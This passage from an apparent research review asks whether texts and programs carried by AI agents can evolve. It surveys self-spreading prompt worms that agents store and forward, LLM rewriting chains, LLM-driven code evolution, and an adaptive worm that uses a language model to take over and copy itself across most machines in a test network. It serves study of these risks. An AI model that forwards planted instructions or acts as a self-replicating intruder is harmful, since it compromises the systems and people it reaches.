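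They withheld the texts and the names of the systems to give developers time to fix them, and they report the search results only as trends. In their tests of GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, agents complied every time, over both single and multiple hops. But they do not say how many trials or chains they ran, so these perfect rates are hard to compare with AgentWorm's. Their chains were also shorter, with three hops compared with AgentWorm's five. Still, the search suggests that a designer can raise a text's mutation tolerance by breeding, much as natural selection under high mutation rates raised the tolerance of Avida programs.

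### Do the surviving variants spread better?

A rewritten text that reaches the fifth hop has survived several chances to fail, but possibly only by luck. Zhang and colleagues did not compare the surviving versions with the original or with one another. Each of their chains also contained a single line of descent, so a better variant had no others to compete with. Their experiment therefore tests tolerance and, indirectly, inheritance, but cannot show selection.

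One of the defence experiments suggests that selection for spread would do little to preserve the worm's harmful task, as with the data theft in Morris II. When agents could not run commands, the task never ran, but the worm spread almost as well. Agents stored the text in 75% of trials and passed it on in 70%, compared with 79% and 76% without the restriction.

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah et al., 2026) studied the spread of texts that urge agents to adopt a belief, such as the importance of protecting whales or the dominance of a particular country, and to pass it on. Agents met in pairs and lost their memory of the conversation afterwards, so a text could survive only in their files. The study used a looser definition of success, counting an agent as infected if its files contained material likely to be passed on, even if the original belief had disappeared.

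Over chains of up to ten hops, some texts changed a great deal and still spread just as well. One that began by promoting American technological dominance ended up describing the agents' dependence on their hardware and operating system. Another kept the idea of a chain of minds but lost its position on the rights of AI systems. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that rewording often made the message more palatable to the agents. These changes were functional, since later agents promoted something different, and they were passed on. Some of the difference from AgentWorm may therefore come from what the researchers required the texts to do, because rewording is more likely to break a text that must preserve precise directions than one that only has to keep spreading.

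Selection may also have helped keep the infection rate steady. At each hop, Papadopoulos and colleagues divided a fixed number of encounters among the agents infected at the previous hop. Successful lines therefore replaced failed ones, whereas a failed AgentWorm chain ended. Weak versions could have disappeared while stronger ones kept the average up. But it is equally possible that the changes did not affect spread, and the researchers did not test early and late versions against each other in the same agents.

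They did compare variants in a separate search. A program tried candidate texts on chains of two hops and scored them, and a language model then wrote new versions of the best ones. Some of the resulting texts included instructions for agents to reproduce all or part of the text word for word. The score rewarded texts for keeping the original belief as well as for spreading, and exact copying is an obvious way to keep the belief, so the result doesn't show that exact copying spreads better. A search that scored spread alone might have produced few such instructions.

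## What repeated rewriting by language models does to a text

AgentWorm's rewritten text became less effective within five hops, but the experiment did not record which changes one agent passed on to the next. Psychologists track such changes with a method called the transmission chain. In 1932, Frederic Bartlett published experiments in which one person retold a story, the next person retold that version, and so on. Researchers now run these chains with language models, where each model receives only the previous model's output and rewrites it for the next.

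The experimenter passes on every text regardless of its content, so no version can die out or displace another. The chains therefore show the effects of copying by rewriting without selection. The texts are mostly stories, news and work messages, and none includes a request to forward it.

### Properties that drift to a common value

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran chains of 50 steps with six models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 70B. The three tasks were to rephrase a text without changing its meaning, to write something new inspired by it, and to continue it. They started from 20 human-written texts and ran five chains per text for every model and task. Software scored every version for toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length.

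Toxicity soon fell to almost zero, whatever the starting text. Positivity changed little when the models only rephrased. On average, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B shortened texts, while GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral lengthened them. Some changes appeared only after repeated rewriting. Reading difficulty, for example, stayed about the same after one step but changed greatly over many.

An attractor is a form towards which repeatedly rewritten texts move, whatever they started as. To locate attractors, Perez and colleagues fitted a straight line that predicts a property's value after 50 steps from its value at the start:

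final value = I + s × starting value

If every further 50 steps had the same effect, the value would approach I / (1 − s), as long as s lies between −1 and 1. This limit is the attractor's position, and 1 − s is its strength. Every combination of model, task and property had an attractor in this sense, but that is a weak finding by itself because even a line with a slope of 0.95 qualifies. The differences in strength are more informative. Attraction was strongest when the models continued a text and weakest when they rephrased it, and stronger for toxicity than for the other properties.

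The slope s also measures inheritance. Biologists estimate a trait's heritability in much the same way, from the slope of a line that predicts offspring from their parents. Descendants keep all the differences between the starting texts at a slope of 1 and none at a slope of 0, so weaker inheritance means stronger attraction. A small loss per step is enough to produce a strong attractor. If each rewriting preserved 98.6% of the differences, half of them would be gone after 50 steps.

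Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, found a strong attractor for expressed certainty, meaning a level that texts drift toward as a model repeatedly rewrites them. They wrote ten versions of a short text about artificial sweeteners, from heavily hedged to absolutely certain, and sent each through 100 chains of 100 steps. At every step, Gemini 3.0 Flash had to share the important parts with the next AI agent. Hedged versions became more confident and confident versions more cautious. On a scale from 0 to 10, the ten versions' average certainty scores spanned 4.81 points at first and 0.60 points by the end, around a value of 4.4.

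A similar tendency may have weakened the tone of authority in AgentWorm's text. But rewriting can also make a text more commanding. When Ghafouri and Ferrara had models repeatedly rewrite a neutral discussion of data privacy, the share of directive language rose from 1.1% to 3.1% as the models turned a set of viewpoints into a list of principles. Neither of their texts was an instruction, so it is unclear whether rewriting would make an instruction more or less commanding.

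The ten versions still differed slightly at the end. Chains that began with an assertive text finished at 4.54 on average, and those that began with a hedged one at 4.29. The statistical test that Ghafouri and Ferrara report (F = 18.05, with 9 and 990 degrees of freedom) allows an estimate of how much this matters:

9 × 18.05 / (9 × 18.05 + 990) ≈ 0.14

The starting version therefore explained about 14% of the variance among the final texts. The rest arose during the rewriting.

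There is a mathematical reason for such traces to fade. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) treat a chain as a random process in which each text depends only on the one before. If the same model rewrites two starting texts under the same instruction, the two sets of possible results can never become easier to tell apart from one step to the next, and they usually become harder. The trace can still last indefinitely if the process has several separate end states, because the starting text then influences which one the chain reaches. For instance, in the chains that Perez and colleagues ran with the Llama 3 models, positivity gathered around two values instead of one.

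Genes copied with random errors also lose the traces of their ancestry unless selection removes the altered copies, so the loss of traces in these chains does not rule out evolution. But selection has to act before the differences disappear, and attractors shorten the time available.

Attractors also depend on the carrier. Perez and colleagues compared two models before and after they were trained to follow instructions, and found that the trained versions moved towards shorter and more difficult texts. A carried text could therefore start to drift in a new direction just because its carriers' owners switched models.

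### Facts can last when tone does not

Facts behave differently because a model cannot supply them from its own habits. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote a 195-word news story about a library renovation and tracked 26 details over 100 steps. On average 8.8 survived, and nearly all the losses came in the first 20 steps. The town's name survived in every chain and vote counts survived in 30% of chains, while percentages, quotations and hedges had half-lives of one to three steps. The story shrank to about 50 words. When the researchers then asked the model to present the result to a human reader, it restored almost nothing.

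Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, found far smaller losses. The messages contained 12 facts about a work task, such as who was responsible for it and when it was due, and passed through six models in one of five formats, from free prose to labelled data fields. A separate grader answered questions from the last message alone. With DeepSeek-v4-flash as the carrier, at least 97.3% of the answers were right in every format. Asking the model to analyse the task before passing it on made the messages longer but changed accuracy by less than two percentage points.

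The instructions probably explain most of the difference between the two studies. Ghafouri and Ferrara asked for the important parts, and Zeng asked for the complete message. The length of the chains matters less, since many details in the news story were lost within three steps. Zeng also cites a study of delegated planning in which accuracy fell from 90.7% to 22.5% over five stages. He thinks such collapses happen when each stage has to transform the content, or when the model is weak. His own weak model, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, got only 61% to 82% of the answers right after six hops.

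Translation chains lie in between, because the model has to preserve the meaning but replace all the words. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026), a study of programs that models repeatedly rewrite, summarises a 2025 experiment on such chains. Distortion built up from step to step, and the amount depended on the length of the chain and the intermediate form of the text.

A carried text can include its own copying instruction, as Morris II did with its request for an exact copy, and so influence how accurately carriers reproduce it. If a rewrite dropped that request, later carriers might summarise the message in their own way, and it would lose its details as quickly as the news story did. Copying accuracy would therefore be heritable, and selection could act on it, much as it did on the mutation routine in Sperl's programs.

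### Wording that moves in circles

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, found that repeated paraphrasing mostly alternates between two sets of similar wordings instead of moving ever further from the original, even though most sentences have an enormous number of paraphrases. They had eight models paraphrase English sentences for 15 rounds and measured how closely each version matched the one from two rounds earlier, on a scale where 1 means identical. Llama 3 70B scored 0.60, GPT-4o 0.81 and Qwen2.5-7B 0.86. The pattern remained when the researchers varied the instructions or switched between four models. It also appeared when the task was to polish, clarify or translate a text.

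Such cycles can arise when a model always chooses the most probable candidate for each token. The same input then almost always produces the same output, so once a sentence recurs, everything that followed it recurs as well. In one chain run by Geng and colleagues, a Qwen model changed "begin" to "start" in a short sentence, changed it back at the next step, and kept alternating.

The result is less clear-cut when the model chooses randomly among the candidates. Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rephrase 450 sentences 500 times each this way. Chains produced an average of 104 to 163 different sentences, depending on the kind of text, and 66% to 76% of chains were still producing new sentences in the last 50 steps. But sentences also recurred, and the researchers estimate that about ten sentences would eventually make up 62% to 74% of a chain's output.

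The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Wang and colleagues also sampled paraphrases at random, but they generated ten at each step and continued with the most probable one, which pushes a chain towards high-probability phrasing. They also counted a similar sentence as a return to an earlier one, whereas Geng and colleagues required an exact match. Together the results suggest that the wording keeps changing indefinitely but stays within a small range.

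A text passed between agents would probably keep changing, as paragraphs did in the chains run by Geng and colleagues. Whole paragraphs rarely recurred within 50 steps, although single sentences did recur. But changes cannot build up if the next step undoes them. When a rewording helps the text spread and the next agent reverses it, only one generation benefits.

### Texts that settle into repetition

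In all these chains, the model has an instruction to transform a text. Stenzel, Zorn and colleagues (2024) gave no such instruction in *Self-Replicating Prompts for Large Language Models*. They fed a model's output back to it as if a user had written it, and the model replied. They wanted to see whether self-replicating texts would appear without anyone designing them, as self-copying expressions had in earlier experiments with simple mathematical languages.

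The experiment covered three small models, with 15 runs each. A run counted as settled when the same text had appeared at least four times at regular intervals, with or without other texts in between. Qwen 1.5, with 0.5 billion parameters, settled after a median of 13 steps, and TinyDolphin, with 1.1 billion, after 21. Mistral 7B took 191 steps on average. The chart of these results ends at 200 steps. If the runs ended there too, some Mistral runs may never have settled, and 191 would be a minimum for the average.

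TinyDolphin started from a string of random letters and numbers, and within a few steps it was responding to its own output with thanks and offers of further help. Qwen repeatedly generated requests for more details about an unspecified task. Mistral started from the question of whether AI will take over the world. About 120 steps later, it was generating agreement with its own previous statements about ethical collaboration, repeatedly swapping words such as "essential" and "vital". The meaning of these late versions hardly changed, but they are not copies by a standard that requires identical text.

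Stenzel and colleagues also built what they call a soup, a small population of messages that several models rewrite. At each step, software picks one message to replace and another as context, and a randomly chosen model writes the replacement. With five messages and two models, TinyDolphin and Qwen, the texts converged on assurances of help or advice about a balanced lifestyle, but they rarely became identical. A typical new message differed from its predecessor by about two characters, because TinyDolphin put a space in front of every message, while Qwen removed the space and added a line break at the end.

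Lineages do not inherit this tiny difference in formatting, although it looks like variation between them. Each model reformats whatever it receives in its own way, so the formatting shows which model wrote a message but carries no information about the message it came from.

A soup of all three models started with passages in several languages. TinyDolphin answered everything in English, and soon all the messages were in English. Adding a small model can therefore reduce the diversity of the whole population. Another run began with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and, after several hundred messages, ended in a discussion of faulty web-page code.

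Stenzel and colleagues conclude that some texts emerge and become established because they contain requests for other agents to repeat them, but none of the examples they print contains such a request. The polite filler recurs because these models produce it in reply to almost anything, including random characters. Earlier copies therefore contribute little to later ones, so the filler is at best a weak replicator. The experiment was also small, with a handful of messages per soup, and it used models that were modest even in 2024. It shows that model output can recur without anyone designing it to, but not that a text can make the agents that read it copy it without having been written for that purpose.

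### Dawkins and Sperber on copying an instruction

The biologist Richard Dawkins coined the word "meme" for a unit of culture that spreads by copying. Critics objected that people copy too inaccurately for ideas to evolve. In his 1999 foreword to Susan Blackmore's book *The Meme Machine*, Dawkins answered that copying an instruction corrects errors in a way that copying a product does not, because the copier grasps what the maker intended. He imagined two lines of children. In one, each child copies the previous child's drawing of a Chinese junk, a kind of sailing ship. Every mistake carries over, and soon nobody can recognise the ship. In the other, each child learns from the last how to fold a junk out of paper. If one child folds a corner crookedly, the next understands that it was meant to meet the centre and folds it there, so errors of this kind do not build up.

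The anthropologist Dan Sperber replied in *An Objection to the Memetic Approach to Culture* (2000) that such correction is a sign of something other than copying. A child who sees a crooked fold and makes a straight one gets the straightness from what they already know about folding paper rather than from the fold. Sperber therefore sets three conditions for inheritance: the original must cause the copy, the two must be alike in the relevant respects, and the information that makes them alike must come from the original. Contagious laughter fails the third condition. One person's laugh sets off another's and the two sound similar, but the second person did not learn how to laugh from the first.

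Dawkins and Sperber were writing about people, but their dispute extends to language models. A model that receives a misspelt instruction usually writes it out correctly, as Dawkins's paper-folders would. The effect on the next copy is the same whether the model grasps the intention in some deeper sense or only reconstructs it plausibly. Sperber's objection applies too, because the correct spelling comes from the model rather than from the text it received.

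A rewritten text can inherit some properties from the original and take others from the model. In Ghafouri and Ferrara's rewriting chains, the town's name came from the original story and the moderate tone came from the model. A rewritten instruction could similarly inherit its task from the original and take its phrasing from the carrier. Inheritance therefore has to be assessed separately for each property of a text.

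### Repair protects the norm

Error correction keeps an instruction working, but it can also remove improvements. If a crooked fold made a paper boat faster, the next child to copy the boat would straighten the fold anyway. An agent rewriting a text likewise has no information about which versions have spread best. It may correct a misspelling that was hiding the text from a filter, or tone down an unusually forceful phrase that persuaded other agents.

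Rewriting should have less effect on changes that look intentional. In Dawkins's example, a child who invents an extra fold and teaches it as part of the method will pass it on. Zeng ran an experiment that tests this for text. After the third hop, he replaced one person's name in the message with a name that appeared nowhere else in it. He then continued each chain for three more hops, both with and without the replacement. The new name survived almost as reliably as the original. Depending on the format, it survived in 83% to 100% of chains, compared with 86% to 100% for the original name in the unaltered chains.

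This is the clearest evidence of inheritance in any of these studies, but Zeng ran the test only with the weak Qwen model, on 28 to 37 chains per format. Nothing else in the message showed that the name was wrong, so the model had no basis for correcting it. Changing a name is also simple and affects no other part of the message.

*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) tested models that could check the text they inherited against their own experience. Agents played 56 small text games whose rules they had to discover. Each agent played once, read its predecessor's note, and wrote a note of at most 300 characters for its successor. A separate model graded the notes rule by rule. With GPT-6.1 Sol, a rule stated correctly in one note was correct in the next 89% of the time. A rule stated wrongly was repeated 60% of the time, corrected 16%, and otherwise omitted.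 For GPT-6 Astra, the figures were 87%, 49% and 20%.

If each handover were independent, these rates would preserve about 38% to 44% of the correct rules and at most 3% of the wrong ones over seven handovers. Wrong rules were rare, so the estimates for them rest on few cases. But the contrast with Zeng's result makes sense, because Liu's agents could compare the note with what happened in their own game, whereas the model in Zeng's chains had nothing to compare the name with.

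Correct rules also became more common along the chain. GPT-6.1 Sol's notes had 30% of the rules right after the first game and 50% after the fifth. Gains built on earlier gains without anyone choosing among the notes, which resembles accumulation, but the agents were learning from experience and no note competed with another. The chain was also inefficient, since eight agents in a row usually did about as well as a single agent did after four games. On the ten games where passing on notes hurt performance the most, the two strongest models recovered 70% and 82% of the loss when each writer could read the full record of earlier games as well as the last note.

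For a text carried by agents, the equivalent of experience would be information about how well each version spreads. An agent that saw which wording its contacts had acted on could keep the more effective version, but ordinary carriers lack this information.

### Telling inheritance from attraction

Selection can work even when inheritance is imperfect. Suppose a changed text reaches *a* times as many new carriers as the unchanged one, and each rewriting preserves the change with probability *p*. The changed version becomes more common relative to the unchanged one if *a* × *p* exceeds 1, which is also the condition for the error threshold. The table applies this condition to the rates above, assuming for the planted name that the risk of loss was equal at each of the three hops.

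| Property | Share preserved per rewriting | Advantage needed to gain ground |
|---|---|---|
| Planted name (Zeng) | 94% to 100% | at most 1.06 |
| Correct rule in a note (Liu) | 87% to 89% | 1.12 to 1.15 |
| Wrong rule in a note (Liu) | 49% to 60% | 1.7 to 2.0 |
| Hedges and claims in a news story (Ghafouri and Ferrara) | about 50% | about 2 |

A change that carriers treat as a fact could spread with a small advantage, while a change of tone might have to double the number of new carriers. A change of wording that raised a carrier's compliance from 60% to 65% would have an advantage of 1.08, which is enough for a change as durable as the planted name, but not for any of the others. That rise in compliance would be larger than the effect most layout changes had on accuracy in the tests by Sclar and colleagues. The durability figures come from ordinary messages, so they can only suggest how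 a carried text would behave.

To measure inheritance in a carried text, a researcher could adapt Zeng's design. Two sets of chains would start from the same text and use the same carriers, but in one set the researcher would make a single change partway through. The researcher would then measure the share of later copies that contain the change in each set. The difference between the two shares is the part that comes from the altered ancestor. If that difference stays well above zero over many rewritings, later copies inherit the change. If both shares are high, the carriers produce the feature by themselves, as Stenzel's models produced polite filler. If both are low, the carriers remove it.

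The change has to be one that carriers would seldom make unprompted, or c will be high from the start. It should also go against the model's habits in some trials and with them in others. Models tend towards moderate language, so a forceful phrase that persists would be stronger evidence than a moderate one.

Even a change that passes this test may not lead to new forms. If rewriting has several attractors, descendants could settle at different ones, and selection could favour the attractor whose texts spread best. Carriers would then keep that version stable by correcting small departures from it. But selection would only be choosing among forms the model already tends to produce. For improvements to accumulate, at least some inherited changes would have to let later rewrites reach forms that the original text seldom led to.

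## Language models as the source of mutations in programs

In a rewriting chain, the model copies and mutates a text in the same step. With programs, the computer can copy the file exactly while a language model supplies the changes. The evolvability barrier exists because random changes nearly always break code, so a model that proposes working changes could lower the barrier without replacing code with prose.

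### A model inside an evolutionary loop

The mutation operator is the procedure that produces changed copies in an evolutionary system. In genetic programming, a field that breeds programs automatically, the operator usually makes random edits. The survey *Evolutionary Machine Learning and Games* (2023) explains that there are too many ways to change code character by character, so researchers usually design the operator to change larger units, such as whole if/else statements. These edits follow the grammar of the programming language but are made without regard to the program's purpose.

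Hemberg, Moskal and O'Reilly (2024), in *Evolving Code with A Large Language Model*, describe an evolutionary algorithm that uses a language model to carry out the evolutionary operators. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is a well-known system of this kind, and *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes its steps. A person supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator, which is software that scores candidates. The system then takes a program from its database and prompts a language model to modify it. It compiles the result and runs it through the evaluator. If the new program works and ranks near the top, the system adds it to the database, where it can become a parent.

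The model can return a diff, which is a list of lines to remove and add, or it can rewrite the whole program. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system of the same type in which the model also combines two programs from the archive. A diff leaves all other lines unchanged, so earlier improvements are much more likely to survive than in a text that each carrier rewrites from start to finish.

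### Repairing several faults at once

*Evolution through Large Models* (Lehman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) introduced the use of language models to mutate programs. Its mutation operator was a small model with 300 million parameters, trained on changes programmers had made to files on the code-sharing site GitHub. Each change came with a commit message, a short note from the programmer saying what the change was for. Given a file and a message, the model predicts the change a programmer would have made.

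The researchers compared how well this model and random edits could repair a short function that adds four bits and returns 0 if the sum is even and 1 if it is odd. They introduced up to five bugs, of which four were misnamed variables and the fifth made the function divide by three instead of two. Each method had to fix all the bugs in a single step.

The random operator's success rate fell exponentially as the number of bugs increased, and with five bugs it failed in all 100,000 trials. If a random edit corrects any one bug with probability *p*, it corrects *k* bugs with probability *p* to the power *k*. At *p* = 0.1, the chance of correcting five bugs is one in 100,000. The language model could repair all five, and its success rate dropped noticeably only when the fifth was added, which was a different kind of bug from the others. The model's edits depend on one another, so after correcting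 one variable name, it is likely to correct the rest in the same way.

A function with five bugs fails its test until all five are fixed, so selection cannot favor a variant that fixes only three. A coordinated change can fix all five in one step.

The test favoured the model, though, because the commit message was "Fixed bugs" and the function contained a plain-English description of the correct behaviour, which the random operator could not use. The random operator was also simple, although Lehman and colleagues tuned it by hand and restricted it to the type of edit these bugs required. They repeated the test on a quadratic formula, whose description left the correct form more open. Adding a second bug sharply reduced the random operator's success but did not affect the model's. Both tests measure the repair of a known function, which is easier than inventing a new one.

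The main experiment came closer to undirected mutation, because its commit messages described the change only in general terms, for example as small. The evolving programs were Python scripts that build two-dimensional robots out of masses and springs, and each was scored by how far its robot travelled. Lehman and colleagues used MAP-Elites, which keeps the best program in each slot of an archive. The archive had 1,728 slots for different combinations of robot height, width and mass. Each run began with one hand-written program and tried about a million changes.

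Most starting programs led to nearly full archives. A program that built a simple square spread more slowly because it had to acquire loops or reuse its own functions before it could make heavy robots, and in some runs these features took a long time to appear. The researchers then trained the model further on the changes accepted into the archive, and a significantly higher share of its proposals ran. In this system, selection can therefore improve the model that produces the mutations as well as the programs.

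### Digital Red Queen: programs that fight

The robots faced a fixed task, but replicators outside the laboratory face defences that change. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) studied a contest of that sort in the game Core War, where programs called warriors share a simulated memory and try to make one another crash. The warriors are written in Redcode, which tolerated almost no random mutations in the Avida experiments.

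A run starts with one warrior. In each round, the software evolves a new warrior to do well against the earlier ones, and the winner joins the opponents for the next round. Within a round, MAP-Elites groups warriors by how many parallel processes they start and how much memory they reach, and keeps the best in each group. GPT-4.1 mini generates the changes to the warriors' code. Its prompt contains a short Redcode manual, the parent's code and an instruction to modify that code in ways that could improve performance, but not the results of earlier battles.

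The score rewards both surviving and eliminating others. If *N* warriors fight for *T* time steps, those still alive at each step share *N*/*T* points. If two warriors fight and one destroys the other halfway through, the winner earns 1.5 points and the loser earns 0.5.

Kumar and colleagues first ran one round of evolution against each of 294 human-written warriors, with 1,000 iterations per round. Warriors that the model wrote without evolution beat 1.7% of the human warriors on average. The evolved warriors as a group beat 89.1% and beat or tied with 96.3%, but most were specialists, and the average one beat or tied with only 27.9%. Sets of eight unevolved warriors together beat 22.1%. The researchers attribute the evolved group's better result to evolution, but eight attempts are a weak baseline for 1,000 iterations against every opponent.

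They then made 96 runs of many rounds (apparently 20 each, since they average over 1,920 archives). They tested the champions against 317 human warriors, and on average, champions from later rounds beat or tied with a larger share of them. The score did not reward performance against these human warriors, so the champions' general ability was a by-product of facing a changing list of opponents. One of the best evolved warriors beat 80% of the human ones.

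A champion that beats its predecessor is not always better overall. Some groups of three warriors behaved like rock, paper and scissors, each beating one and losing to the other. Such cycles were 77% fewer when new warriors had to face up to ten previous champions instead of only the latest. The progress therefore depended partly on software that kept old champions as opponents.

### Did the runs converge?

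Champions from different runs behaved more alike in later rounds. Kumar and colleagues described each champion by its scores against all the human warriors, and these profiles varied less between runs. The code stayed as varied as before, which they measured with a model that converts source code into numerical vectors. The researchers compare this to convergent evolution, in which separate species evolve similar traits, such as eyes, through different genetic changes.

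The trend was weak and showed up only across many runs. According to the fitted curve, complete convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. The cause is also uncertain, because the same model proposed the changes in every run, and its biases could have pushed the warriors towards similar tactics. The code stayed varied, which is evidence against that explanation, but the vectors may partly reflect names and comments, which have no effect in battle. Repeating the runs with a different mutation operator would help separate the model's influence from that of selection.

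The experiment also lacks a comparison with random mutation, which Kumar and colleagues expect to be far slower. Earlier researchers evolved warriors with random operators, though mostly in small versions of the game. The experiment therefore shows that programs in a brittle language can improve when a model proposes the changes, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement required a model. Ofria's Redcode programs also had a different task, which was to copy themselves.

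### How many proposed changes still run

The nearest equivalent to the neutral fraction would be the share of proposed changes that leave a program working as well as before. Papers on these systems seldom report it. *Improving VLMs on Scientific Chart Analysis via Autonomous Evolution* (2026) notes that model-written modules often break when they run, so its system rejects faulty candidates with checks that take little compute before a full evaluation. *irace-evo* (2025) describes C++ variants that fail to compile and attributes the errors mainly to the prompt, the model and its sampling settings.

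*REASONING COMPILER* (2025) describes a system in which language models choose ways to speed up existing code. The share of steps in which every proposal was invalid was 10.5% for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, below 0.2% for two larger open models, and zero for GPT-4o mini and o1-mini. These rates make the models look more reliable than they are, because the models chose from a fixed set of legal transformations and a step passed if at least one proposal was valid. A valid transformation could also make the code slower.

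A low share of working proposals would not stop these systems. A parent program stays in the archive until something better displaces it, so failed offspring waste computing but cannot wipe out the parent, even above the error threshold. A rise in scores is therefore weak evidence that most changes are harmless.

### Do the gains accumulate?

If the model could have written the best program from scratch, gains have not accumulated. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tested this on nine mathematical problems, such as packing circles into a square to maximize the sum of their radii. They gave ShinkaEvolve and two simpler methods $20 each per problem. The first simple method asked the model for many independent programs and kept the best, and it matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. The second showed the model a random selection of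 earlier programs that had run successfully, regardless of score, and it matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six.

The researchers ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, so another run could have reversed some of these results. On one problem, where the goal is to find the largest possible set of vectors, both simple methods reached 438, while AlphaEvolve had reported 593. Selection over many generations may have helped AlphaEvolve there, but it probably also had a much larger budget. A high final score alone is not enough to show that a lineage built one improvement on another.

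In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) examined program lineages from 121 runs of four systems, including ShinkaEvolve. Each run had 100 search iterations. The best program was typically six generations from the starting program on mathematical tasks and four on programming contests. Most of the other branches were dead ends. So changes built on one another, but over only a few generations.

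About 30% of the lines that models added were identical to lines deleted earlier in the same run. Edits most often adjusted numerical settings, but edits that changed a program's design or efficiency were more likely to raise its score. A language model classified the edits, and its labels exactly matched a person's for about three quarters of a sample of 200 edits.

Some of the gains appeared only on the evaluator's own tests. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored the contest programs on the organisers' hidden tests and found that two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of their problems. In one case, a program's public score rose while its rating on the hidden tests fell by 1,610 points.

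### How directed changes differ from Darwinian mutation

Biologists call mutation random because a change is no more likely to occur when it would help the organism, even though some changes are more likely than others. Mutations from a model that merely avoids broken code would still be random in this sense, since they would favour working programs but not better ones. The commit messages in the robot experiment came close to producing this kind of mutation, although a model trained on programmers' changes has probably also learned to favour improvements.

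Other systems give the model more direction. The one for chart analysis shows the model six questions that the parent program answered wrongly, with the right answers, so that the model can work on actual failures. The next mutation therefore draws directly on information that Darwinian selection conveys through the deaths of unsuccessful variants. An agent that passes on a text usually lacks such information.

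Directed changes should speed up adaptation because fewer offspring fail, several parts of a program can change together, and the model can aim at a known weakness. The bug experiment supports the second reason most clearly. But some of the speed comes from what people put in the prompt. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve on circle packing with its usual prompt, which contains expert advice about good arrangements, and it reached the best previously reported bound in all three runs. When they removed most of the advice, it reached that bound in one of three runs.

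### The range of the changes

The same training that helps a model write working code could also confine it to familiar code. *Mutation Without Variation* describes a test with small programs that steer an agent around a grid. A model changed a program 300 times in a row, and the software accepted every valid version, so there was no selection. The researchers counted how many different programs appeared, and how many different structures remained when they ignored details such as left and right. For comparison, they also ran chains of changes in which an operator replaced parts of the program with randomly generated ones.

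| Source of changes | Different programs | Different structures |
|---|---|---|
| Random replacement | about 270 | about 143 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, asked for "exploratory modifications" | 269 | 140 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, asked for "minor but meaningful modifications" | 52 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, asked for "a small mutation" | 52 | 1.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, narrowest chain | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-5 Mini with reasoning, widest chain | 301 | 225 |

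The first four rows are averages over repeated chains. Across 50 wordings of the request, 87% of Gemini's chains visited fewer than 20 structures. Many chains ended up alternating between a few programs, much as repeatedly paraphrased sentences do.

A lineage that keeps returning to the same few structures has far fewer starting points for finding new functions, which could block the route that neutral drift gave Wagner's RNA populations. However, a coordinated edit can reach programs further from each starting point.

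The paper attributes the narrowing to the use of language models in general, but its own results fit poorly with that explanation. One prompt wording made Gemini as exploratory as the random operator, and GPT-5 Mini with reasoning found more structures than the random operator did. The comparison of models used only one chain for each model and prompt. The researchers also did not run the programs to see what they did, so some of the structural variety may have been useless, and programs with the same structure may have behaved differently.

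Selection can also take a search beyond what the model would produce by itself. Neither the robots nor Redcode was familiar to the models, and evolved warriors did far better than those GPT-4.1 mini wrote unaided. Familiarity still helped, as Lehman's model made more useful changes after the researchers redesigned the robot-building commands to look more like ordinary Python.

Software can also enforce variety. *ShinkaEvolve* compares each proposal with the existing programs, and if one is too similar, a second model judges whether it is meaningfully new. In *Digital Red Queen*, removing the separate slots for different kinds of warrior made the search perform worse, especially in later rounds.

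The way people formulate a problem also limits what a search can find. One of the nine mathematical problems is to find the lowest possible bound on a certain quantity. AlphaEvolve and all three methods in the study by Gideoni and colleagues lowered the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. The researchers then reformulated the problem so that programs could search a larger class of functions, and all three methods reached 0.3482. The reformulation lowered the bound by more than ten times as much as the original search had. None of the systems could have made this change, because the formulation was not part of the code they were allowed to edit.

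### The program around the programs

These systems are relevant to tolerance and, to a lesser extent, accumulation. A model can make useful changes to ordinary code and even to Redcode, and some of those changes build on earlier ones. But this is breeding, because an outside program stores the parents, requests the changes, scores the results and decides which to keep.

The distinction holds for systems that edit themselves. In *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), coding agents rewrite their own code and can become better at rewriting it. They cannot edit the procedure that keeps the archive of agents and picks the parents, and their scores come from coding benchmarks.

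Digital Red Queen is closer to natural selection, because a warrior's score depends on surviving among other warriors rather than on matching a target. Some warriors copy themselves around the memory as a tactic, but those copies disappear when the battle ends. The next generation comes from source code in the software's archive, which keeps warriors based on their scores, regardless of how many copies they made.

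## Worms that carry a language model and repair their own code

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026) describes a worm that copies itself from machine to machine and uses a language model to work out how to reach each one. Unlike the warriors in Digital Red Queen, it needs no outside program to produce its next generation. The worm has two parts. One is the model, whose weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine its output) are public, so anyone can run it. The other is the harness, an ordinary program that gives the model tools, stores its notes and carries out its commands. The worm carries its own agent, while prompts such as Morris II need somebody else's agent to act on them.

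### The contained test

The researchers built an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, including servers, office computers and small devices. They planted at least one security weakness in each and installed no active defences. Then they started a single agent and let it run for seven days without human help. They repeated this 15 times.

On average, the agents identified 31.3 weaknesses, gained full control of 23.1 machines and started copies of themselves on 20.4, or 61.8% of the 33-machine network. The longest line of descent in a run averaged 5.1 generations, and the maximum was seven. Guan and colleagues report that the agents took control of 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70%. The 73.8% is the number of machines taken over divided by the number of weaknesses identified.

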